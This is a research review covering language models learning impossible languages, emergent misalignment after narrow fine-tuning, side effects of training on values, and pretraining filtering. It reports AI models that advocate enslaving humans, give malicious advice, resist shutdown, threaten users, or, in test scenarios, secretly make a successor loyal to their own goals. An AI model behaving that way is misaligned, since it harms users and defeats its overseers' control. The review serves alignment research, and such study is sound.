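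The results were less clear when Yang and colleagues compared all the languages together. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 to learn than English with its tokens shuffled in groups of three. A classifier used to separate natural from impossible languages by perplexity reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less difference between natural and impossible languages. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and compared each language with six impossible versions of it. The natural language had the lower average perplexity in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Many pairs of perplexity curves almost coincided. Perplexity also varied much more between natural languages than between a language and its impossible versions, so no perplexity threshold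 could separate possible languages from impossible ones.

Part of this result fits the locality hypothesis. One of the six rules swapped only the first and third tokens of a sentence, and another reversed the sentence, so both kept most neighbouring tokens together. For each of these rules, the impossible version did at least as well as the natural version in seven of the nine languages. When the rule swapped neighbouring tokens throughout the sentence, the natural version did better in eight of the nine. The count of 28 treats a near-tie the same as a large gap.

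Locality doesn't explain everything, because it predicts that shuffling whole sentences would produce large, consistent gaps. Other studies found such gaps, but Ziv and colleagues did not. They used a different tokenizer and other training settings, which they acknowledge could have affected the curves. But they argue that if learning speed is supposed to explain why some languages don't exist, the result shouldn't depend on such details. The computing time they report suggests a single training run per corpus, so chance may have decided some of the close comparisons.

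Results for reversed text vary widely between experiments. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss for GPT-2 of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text, a far larger gap than in the other experiments. That study used only one run per condition.

### Can people learn impossible languages?

There is limited evidence for the dispute's assumption that people can't learn these languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of languages arbitrary, because no theory determines how much more impossible one language is than another. Kallini and colleagues also acknowledge that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, and say they chose examples they considered uncontroversial.

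A few experiments have taught people impossible rules. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes brain-imaging studies that compared rules based on structure with rules based on fixed word positions, to see whether both activated part of Broca's area, a brain region associated with syntax. In one such study, by Musso and colleagues (2003), participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Futrell and Mahowald cite this study in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to Bowers and Mitchell and other critics.

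Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a model can be informative about human learning even if it learns impossible languages, since people may be able to learn them too. They also correct Bowers and Mitchell, noting that Kallini and colleagues found every impossible version harder than English, not just two. In their view, the models show that the biases needed for learning a language can be soft preferences, many of them useful for other tasks too, rather than strict limits on which grammars a learner can consider.

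The Italian study is weaker support than it appears, because the participants already had a native language and could treat the impossible rules as a puzzle. Hunter expects people to have some success with counting rules in the laboratory, perhaps by using abilities other than those a child uses to acquire a language. Two different ways of learning would then produce similar accuracy. The experiments with language models also measure accuracy and learning speed, so they could have the same problem.

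Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose a way to move beyond a single pass-or-fail test. Their programme has four phases:

1. Collect clear examples of possible and impossible languages.
2. Train models on closely matched pairs of them.
3. Work out which biases explain the results, and state explicitly how each might correspond to something in human learners.
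4. Change the models' design, data or training task to make them separate the two kinds of language better, and return to the second phase.

Current models have almost perfect memory for long stretches of text. Limiting that memory might strengthen their preference for locality and would test whether human memory limits have the same effect. Kallini and Potts include Hunter's proposed languages among the pairs to study. They also hope that models could eventually provide evidence about languages not yet known to be possible or impossible. Researchers would need to hold out some known languages as a test, because a model repeatedly adjusted to separate the familiar examples would separate those anyway.

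### Larger models and earlier training

All the experiments on natural text described so far used small models trained from scratch. Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on impossible versions of BabyLM. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each impossible language than on its control:

| Language | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
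|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Word counting | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to scale, and argue that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens, so their results also reflect what they learned in pretraining. Among the Qwen models, which all had the same amount of pretraining, a 28-fold increase in size narrowed the gap for the fixed shuffle only from 22% to 17%, and even the smallest was far less affected than GPT-2. This suggests that pretraining mattered more than size, although the model families differ in other ways. The gap for the random shuffle did not shrink as the Qwen models got larger. This would be expected if much of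 that gap comes from randomness that no model can learn to predict.

Earlier training can also make an impossible language harder for a model to learn. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on artificial strings for 500 steps, less than 2% of its training steps, before giving it 25,000 steps of ordinary web text. The strings contained no words, only symbols for nested phrases, agreement and elements moved from one position to another. The model learned reversed text less readily, relative to natural text, than a model that had started on interleaved brackets. Its score on a standard grammar test did not improve.

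## Narrow training data and its effects on other values, 2025–2026

Experiments with impossible languages measure how well a model learns the kind of text it trains on, but researchers studying values also need to know what else the training changes. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect that the researchers discovered by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with insecure code. When they then asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

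Emergent misalignment is broad bad conduct that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Insecure code is ambiguous data because it fits "write insecure code", "harm the user" and "behave badly" equally well. Betley and colleagues concluded that the examples had to imply malicious intent to cause broad misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues recount in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) that models did not become broadly misaligned when told that the bad code was for educational purposes.

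Later datasets cast some doubt on that conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists bad medical, financial and sports advice among the data with this effect. It also lists a collection of unpopular tastes, where the answers show no obvious malice, such as "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos."

One explanation is that fine-tuning on bad answers makes the assistant more likely to take on the character of a villain. Pretraining text contains all kinds of people, including villains, and a model learns to write in their voices. Such a character behaves badly on every subject. On this view, most of the generalization comes from what the model learned in pretraining. The rival explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on prompts that resemble the training prompts, and changes them less as prompts become less similar.

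Betley and colleagues fine-tuned base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants. After training on insecure code, the misalignment rate was 58% when the text labelled the model's turns "Assistant" and 6% when it labelled them "User_2". After training on secure code, the rates were 3% and 2%. Much of the misalignment was therefore tied to the assistant's role. But inputs similar to the training data also increased it, as did asking for an answer in Python.

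### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues tested the similarity explanation on 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations to get a central point μ. They then measured how far each new prompt x was from that point:

distance(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where h(x) is the original model's activation at the last token of the prompt. The new prompts were 822 requests from real chatbot users, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them in a harmful way. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 rated the evilness of each answer from 0 to 100.

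The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers were. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The original model's activations therefore predict fairly well which prompts will get evil answers.

The forecast covers groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. Averaging within a group removes much of the noise, so the correlation for single prompts would be weaker. Open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer, and they tended to be closer to the three advice datasets. That could explain part of the correlation for those datasets, but Li and colleagues found no such strong tendency for insecure code.

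Distance also predicts the evilness of answers poorly at a finer scale. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the evilness of the answers often changed greatly, but its correlation with distance was only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction in activation space that they fitted to earlier evilness scores was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

The researchers also kept the content of the training data but changed its form. Bad medical advice became the output of a Python function, and insecure code became an answer to someone asking for advice. Misalignment was about half as common with the code versions as with the advice versions. The similarity explanation predicts this result, because the questions in the usual test look much more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

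To test the character explanation, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that they had simply instructed to be evil. Across four models, the correlation with distance averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 under the evil instruction. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the correlation under the instruction varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for Google's Gemma 3 and −0.66 for an Olmo model, which had almost the same correlation after fine-tuning, −0.65. The experiment counts against a uniform switch, but fine-tuning could still produce a character that appears more strongly in some contexts than in others.

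The models' activations provide stronger evidence against a single evil character. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues extracted a direction in activation space associated with its misaligned answers. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead of its own raised the rate to 15.3%.

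### Features that resemble characters

Vetter and colleagues started from the character explanation. They used sparse autoencoders to compare models fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into many features, each responding to a more or less recognizable kind of text. The harmful data strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. It weakened features for refusals, safety and the assistant's identity.

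To test whether such features can cause misalignment, the team added them one at a time to the activations of well-behaved models. About a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. With the strongest feature, Gemma 3 gave misaligned but coherent answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In a misaligned Gemma 2 model, strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty lowered the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 1.25%.

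It is less clear that fine-tuning works mainly through these features, because the ones it changed most were not the ones with the strongest effects. The features also produced different kinds of bad behavior. In Gemma 2, one led to megalomaniac declarations, another to rigid rules about men and women, and a third to calls for mass mobilization. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that different datasets change a model in different directions.

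The team then searched a million web documents for the features' origins. The documents that activated the features most strongly described fictional villains, domination and abuse, or were written in a mocking tone. These documents are a stand-in for the models' pretraining data, which is not public, and a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. A direct test would be to pretrain the model again without such documents, but this required more computing power than the team had available.

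Researchers fine-tuned models on human-written documents. Even with light editing and suitable prompts added, the documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. So the content of the documents mattered, but so did the form or the machine-written style of the answers.

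Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make the assistant adopt a character learned in pretraining, without teaching the model anything new. The two explanations would then be compatible, because pretraining would supply the characters and similarity to the training data would influence the contexts in which the assistant adopts them.

### Some bad examples matter more than others

Paulo and colleagues examined which individual examples cause the effect. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. They then used influence functions, the method Dai and colleagues applied to grammar, to rank the examples, and retrained without some of them:

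| Removed from the training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 45% |
| A random 20% | barely changed |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference to the model's broad conduct, so an example's influence on that conduct is not the same as how harmful it looks. Part of the difference between more and less influential examples may reflect how well the model learned to give bad career advice. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential fifth of the data, the model also gave less bad career advice. The most influential examples differed between model families and sizes, so a ranking made for one model was less useful for filtering another's data.

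### Topic and task

Li and colleagues' distance combines everything about a prompt, including its subject, form and tone. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separates a prompt's domain, which is its subject, from its task, which is what it asks the model to do. The study combines three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training prompts, and each prompt has both a good and a bad answer.

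The bad answers vary with the task. When a user who has felt well for months asks whether to stop taking an antidepressant, the adviser says to go ahead. A tutor teaches mountain bikers to ride at a speed at which they feel confident, even if it is too fast for their skill. A critic praises a post that tells new investors to put all their money in one industry. A summary turns a warning about owning too much of an employer's stock into a recommendation.

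Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on the bad answers from each of the 12 cells, then tested it on new prompts from all of them. Another model rated the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. With all three original models, bad conduct spread widely, though it usually spread most strongly to cells with the same task. A model trained on bad medical tutoring would typically behave worse as a sports tutor than as a critic of medical texts. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, perhaps because in both the model can tell the user what to do.

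The training task also affected the total amount of misalignment. These are the averages over all 12 test cells for models based on Olmo 3 7B:

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad tutoring | 62.7% |
| Bad advice | 52.3% |
| Bad critique | 46.7% |
| Bad summaries | 24.2% |
| Any bad answers about finance | 47.9% |
| Any bad answers about medicine | 46.1% |
| Any bad answers about sports | 45.5% |

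The average varied by almost 40 points across tasks but only 2.4 points across domains. The choice of categories may exaggerate this contrast, since medicine, finance and sports all involve people risking their health or money, while summarizing a text and advising a person are very different activities. Some prompts, such as a request to summarize a passage about mathematics, also leave little room for an answer that is both harmful and sensible. Askin and colleagues had a model rate 240 other prompts by how much room they left for such answers, and the prompts with more room tended to get more misaligned answers.

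Good conduct spread more evenly than misalignment had. When the team fine-tuned the misaligned models again on good answers, answers from almost any cell brought misalignment close to zero, whichever cell had caused it. The original models had gone through extensive safety training, so a few good examples may have been enough to restore what they had already learned.

### A synthetic world with controlled pretraining

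Most researchers can't afford to vary a large model's pretraining. Askin and colleagues therefore built artificial languages for a small GPT-2 model, which let them control every stage of its training.

The basic unit is a step, which stands for an idea. Each step has its own small grammar for expressing it in several strings of tokens. A domain consists of 16 steps and the probabilities that one follows another. A prompt is a task label followed by a sequence of three to six steps, and the task determines which steps belong in the answer.

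Every task has two possible answers. For the sequence 4, 25, 46, one task has the last step, 46, as its "aligned" answer and the first step, 4, as its "misaligned" answer. Neither is better in itself. The names only indicate which answer the later training favours:

1. In pretraining, the model learns both kinds of answer in all domains and tasks.
2. In alignment training, it learns to give the aligned answer everywhere.
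3. In about ten further steps, it trains on misaligned answers from a single domain and task.

In one experiment, the last stage taught the model to choose a step that occurred more than once in the sequence over one that occurred only once. The share of misaligned answers then rose on other tasks too:

| Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First step that occurs once (the trained task) | First step that occurs more than once | 84 to 93 |
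| Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Step that makes up the majority | First other step | about 0 |

The ranges cover five domains, including one with almost nothing in common with the training domain. The domain again made little difference. In a larger world, Askin and colleagues left two domains out of all three stages of training, so the model had no direct evidence about aligned or misaligned answers in them. After the model trained on misaligned answers in another domain, misaligned answers to the same task also rose by 21 to 37 points in the two missing domains.

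The team also varied the proportion of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% and kept the later alignment training the same. They then trained each model on misaligned answers to one task and measured the average rate of misaligned answers in all other cells. The rate stayed between 15% and 18% when they trained on the easiest task, but rose from about 7% to 15% as the pretraining proportion increased when they trained on the hardest. The learned prior therefore affected how far the effects of later training spread, though only for the hard task. The team trained just one model for each proportion.

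These languages also help test the character explanation. Askin and colleagues found that adding a single direction to an aligned model's activations lowered its share of aligned answers from 96% to 23%. The training data contains no villains or other people, so finding a direction that causes bad conduct is not enough to show that a character is responsible.

### How 66 values affect one another

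Training on good values also has side effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Liu and colleagues measured such effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding and respecting people's right to take risks that mainly affect themselves.

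The team trained a separate model for each value, using four base models and two methods. In preference training, each model learned from 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer fit the value better. Existing data had enough pairs for only 49 of the 66 values. In supervised fine-tuning, each model learned from 5,000 synthetic examples. The base models had to learn to follow instructions before preference training, so the team first trained them on a filtered corpus that excluded every example a model classified as relevant to any of the values.

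They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. For each value v₂, a judge model scored how well a model's actions fit that value, from 0 to 1. If the average score is a before training on another value v₁ and a′ afterwards, the effect of v₁ on v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a,

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ < a.

A positive result is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved, and a negative one is the share of the original score that it destroyed. To take invented numbers, suppose a model scores 0.60 on admitting uncertainty. After training on giving clear answers without hedging, it scores 0.45, so

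G = (0.45 − 0.60) / 0.60 = −0.25.

If training on correcting bad advice instead raised the score to 0.70, the result would be 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

Each combination of base model and training method gives a matrix of effects, with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 tested ones. For Qwen-3-8B after preference training, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33. The average absolute effect on other values was 0.18, and the most negative effect was −0.79. Some of the 0.18 is noise, because random variation in either direction raises an absolute average, but the side effects were clearly not small compared with the intended ones.

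The pattern of side effects was similar across models. Correlations between the matrices of different base models ranged from 0.87 to 0.94 for the same training method, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 between the two methods. How developers teach a value may therefore affect its side effects more than which of these base models they use. But the two methods also used different data and starting points, so the training algorithm may not be the cause.

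Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the matrices without training on the values. Comparing the values' written descriptions was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. In the best method, the base model wrote answers supporting and opposing each value, and the researchers took the average difference in activations between the two sets. Values with similar differences tended to affect each other, with a correlation of 0.45. No measure of similarity could have exceeded a correlation of about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty.

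A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but similarity between activations is still a much better predictor than similarity between descriptions. This suggests that two values can change together even when they sound unrelated. The same measure helped predict how firmly models hold several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on six values each, put an answer that violated those values into the conversation, and had the user ask for more. Models whose six values had similar activations were more likely to return to those values (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions did not significantly predict this.

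The matrix does not separate generalization from direct training. Liu and colleagues assigned each preference pair to only one value's training set, but a pair could be relevant to several values. The training set for honest feedback may therefore have included direct examples of resisting pressure to agree, another value on the list. To measure generalization alone, they would have had to remove the pairs relevant to the tested value from the training set and retrain the model.

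### Side effects that readers do not foresee

Side effects of this kind also occur in commercial models. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 small datasets, each of which made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed. Many look like ordinary training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on a dataset of everyday questions unrelated to distress responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

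Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and choose, from the eight behaviours, one that each dataset would cause. The analysis covers 21 people and 64 datasets. Many datasets caused more than one behaviour, so a random guess would have been right half the time:

| | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
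| Named the one behaviour Ye and colleagues had in mind | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers did only a little better than chance. 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have done better. GPT-5.6 benefited from this high rate because it usually named resistance to shutdown when it missed the intended behaviour. Its 57% on the intended behaviour is better evidence that it could tell the datasets apart. Larger models did not always do better.

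Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion. Effects that were harder to predict carried over less often. Those that three AI models had all predicted correctly appeared in all five other models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for those that all three had missed. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data again.

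## Leaving a subject or an era out of pretraining, 2025–2026

Vetter and colleagues could not afford to pretrain a model again without the web documents they suspected of teaching it to play villains. A few other teams have pretrained new models after removing one subject from the text, or everything published after a certain year. How well this works seems to depend on whether the removed text taught facts or conduct.

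### Filtering for knowledge and for conduct

Filtering has worked fairly well for specialist knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed biology text used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Their models kept their general abilities and resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, though they could still use that information when it was in the prompt.

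Removing toxic or otherwise harmful text has not reliably made models behave better. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Two earlier studies found that filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad answers, even after safety training.

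O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a crime, and it may need examples of bad conduct to learn what to avoid. They offer this as speculation, but it fits the linguists' distinction between direct and indirect evidence. Nobody can work out a laboratory technique from novels and cookery blogs, but almost any text in which people treat each other well or badly could help a model learn how to behave.

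### Removing text about AI

Pretraining text contains many stories about murderous computers and technical articles on how AI systems might deceive their makers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this material will learn that AI systems behave badly, and will then behave badly itself when a prompt identifies it as an AI. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained it on 50 billion tokens. A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000 by their estimate.

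The team filtered documents using a list of words and phrases. Some were enough to remove a document on their own, including the names of fictional machines like HAL 9000, the names of AI companies, and technical terms such as "large language models". Otherwise, a document was removed only if it contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The team wanted the list to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of text about misaligned AI while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. The final version flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. To keep the total amount of data constant, the team replaced the flagged documents with randomly chosen repeats of the remaining ones.

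The filter is so broad that it removes much more than stories about evil machines. One removed document is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course. Since "transformer" is one of the words that are enough on their own to get a document removed, the filter probably also removed many articles about electrical equipment.

Besides the unfiltered and filtered models, the team trained two models on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems choosing misaligned actions in high-stakes situations, while the other's described them choosing aligned actions in similar situations, often after considering the alternative.

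The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals that its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The questions come in two sets:

- **Article questions.** Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety. The synthetic documents describe scenarios similar to these, with thousands of documents of each kind per question, so they come close to being direct evidence.
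- **Textbook questions.** The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook, and the team generated no documents for them. Any effect of the synthetic documents on this set has to come from generalization.

The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
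| Unfiltered, with documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate on both sets, as the hypothesis predicts. The documents about misaligned AI raised it only on the questions they resembled. The favourable documents had by far the largest effect, and it was almost as strong on the textbook questions. Adding them to filtered text lowered the rates further, to about 4% on both sets.

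Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples is more useful than removing bad ones. One reason may be that the filtered model had almost no examples of an AI facing a high-stakes choice, so it had to extrapolate from how people behave in other situations.

### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then with preference training on about 270,000 pairs of replies. The next table compares the base models with the finished assistants, which were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

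| Pretraining text | Article questions, base model | Article questions, assistant | Textbook questions, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9.2% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

The effects of pretraining persisted through post-training, but the advantage from filtering shrank from 14 points to 6 on the article questions. The favourable documents still gave an advantage of 24 points. Most of the post-training safety data concerned requests for dangerous or toxic material, so it did not directly address the deception and power-seeking in the test. More relevant post-training might have reduced the differences further.

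The instructions given to the assistants provide a more direct test of the hypothesis. If a model learns from text about AI that AI systems behave badly, adding the words "You are an AI assistant" should make the unfiltered model behave worse and have little effect on the filtered one. As predicted, the unfiltered model's rate rose from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions, while the filtered model's rates rose by only about one point. The words made no difference to the model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI, although the hypothesis would predict a large effect there.

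That model had the highest misalignment rate of the four before post-training, but afterwards its rate was lower than that of either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that plentiful bad examples early in training may make bad conduct easier for post-training to target. This can't fully explain the result, because the model's misalignment rate had already fallen sharply near the start of midtraining, while it was still training on the same share of bad documents. The team has no clear explanation. It trained only one model per condition, so chance may have played a part.

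The favourable documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment. When the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining text was consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained on the favourable documents recommended absolute censorship as a policy for ruling the world. Fine-tuning on ordinary programming and multiple-choice data left all the models' misalignment rates about the same. The favourable documents therefore changed the model's default behaviour, but apparently not how it generalized from bad examples.

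### Can the results be trusted?

Choosing a letter in a two-option test is very different from acting. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and their models were too weak for realistic tasks that require tools or long plans. But they found that models fine-tuned on bad advice chose misaligned answers far more often, so the test can detect at least one known kind of misalignment.

Multiple-choice tests can also mislead in a more mechanical way. A model that always chooses the first option will score 50% when the researchers average over both orders of the options, whatever its values. The unfiltered base model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which would have pushed its score toward 50% and exaggerated the benefit of filtering. This effect is probably modest. For most prompts, the base models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. Suppose a model chooses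 the first option 60% of the time because it answers a fifth of the questions purely by position. If it would otherwise choose the misaligned action as often as the filtered model, its measured rate would be

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35%.

Position would then account for about 4 of the 14 points between the two models.

The large effect of the favourable documents may also depend on how closely they resemble the test. Tice and colleagues midtrained other models on fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these stories worked much less well. The textbook questions are new to the models, but they pose the same kinds of dilemma as the article questions, in the same format. The results therefore show that the models generalize to new questions about familiar risks, while the stories suggest that they generalize much less from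 more distant examples, at least for models of this size.

The most important missing comparison for the filtered model is a matched random control. The filter removed many articles about war, government and software, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from removing text about AI and how much from removing violent or gloomy text in general.

The order of the training data matters as well as its content. The team also tried adding the favourable documents only during midtraining, or only during a further billion tokens of training at the very end:

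| When the model trained on the favourable documents | Base model | Assistant, with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9% | 13% |
| Only during midtraining | 6% | 24% |
| Only at the very end | 1% | 15% |

These are misalignment rates on the article questions. Adding the documents later in training had a stronger effect on the base model, even though the two late versions used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Much of that advantage disappeared in post-training. Timing mattered even more for the documents about misaligned AI. After post-training, the model that saw them only in midtraining or at the very end had a rate of about 45%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model and 27% for the model that saw them throughout. Text about AI was removed from every stage of the filtered models' training, so their results don't show when that text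 has its effect.

Guessing does not explain the filtered model's better answers. If it had stopped understanding the questions and guessed, its score on the two-option questions would have moved toward 50%, but the score moved the other way. Its average score on general ability tests was also almost unchanged, at 0.48 compared with 0.49. On personality tests, however, it was closer to chance, and as a base model it scored higher than the unfiltered one on undesirable traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues think it had little idea how an AI system should behave.

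A different kind of ignorance could still explain the result. A model with almost no knowledge of AI might ignore the word "AI" and choose whatever a decent person would do. That would be a real improvement on this test, but it might not help when the right choice depends on how an assistant's position differs from a person's, for example that it could copy itself or interfere with its own training.

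### Adding moral commentary to harmful text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared removal with addition under better-matched conditions. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. A classifier rated every document for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and documents rated 3 or higher made up 5.5% of the tokens.

For the filtered model, the team left the harmful documents in the training data but excluded them from the loss, so the model was never trained to predict them. This kept every other document at the same point in training as in the unfiltered run. Tice and colleagues did not control for document order in this way.

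In the main alternative, the team kept the harmful documents and inserted a short reflection into each one, and into an equal amount of harmless text. Another language model wrote the reflections in the first person, drawing on a 35-article constitution that covered topics such as honesty, dignity and the use of power. Reflections averaged 53 tokens, and each followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's turns in conversation. The team wanted to teach the model a consistent persona for the assistant before post-training. Reflections appeared in about 10% of documents but made up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

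All the models then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant answered in the persona's voice. The team tested them in three ways:

- **Following the constitution.** Each of 678 questions offered four actions, only one of which complied with the constitution.
- **Moral dilemmas.** These came from an existing collection that the team had not targeted in training. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available.
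- **Resisting jailbreaks.** Eight sets of attacks tried to make the model comply with harmful requests.

The model trained on reflections from the start did better than the unfiltered and filtered models on all three, and filtering produced no comparable improvement. On the dilemmas, it chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two models ranked learning and creativity highest.

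Another comparison, on smaller models, suggests why commentary worked better than removal. Minder and colleagues kept the reflections but excluded the harmful documents around them from the loss, and the model followed the constitution about as poorly as one trained without reflections. The reflections seem to have helped mainly when the model also learned to predict the text they commented on. This fits the suggestion that a model may need to learn about bad conduct to avoid it, though the experiment doesn't show how the two kinds of text interact.

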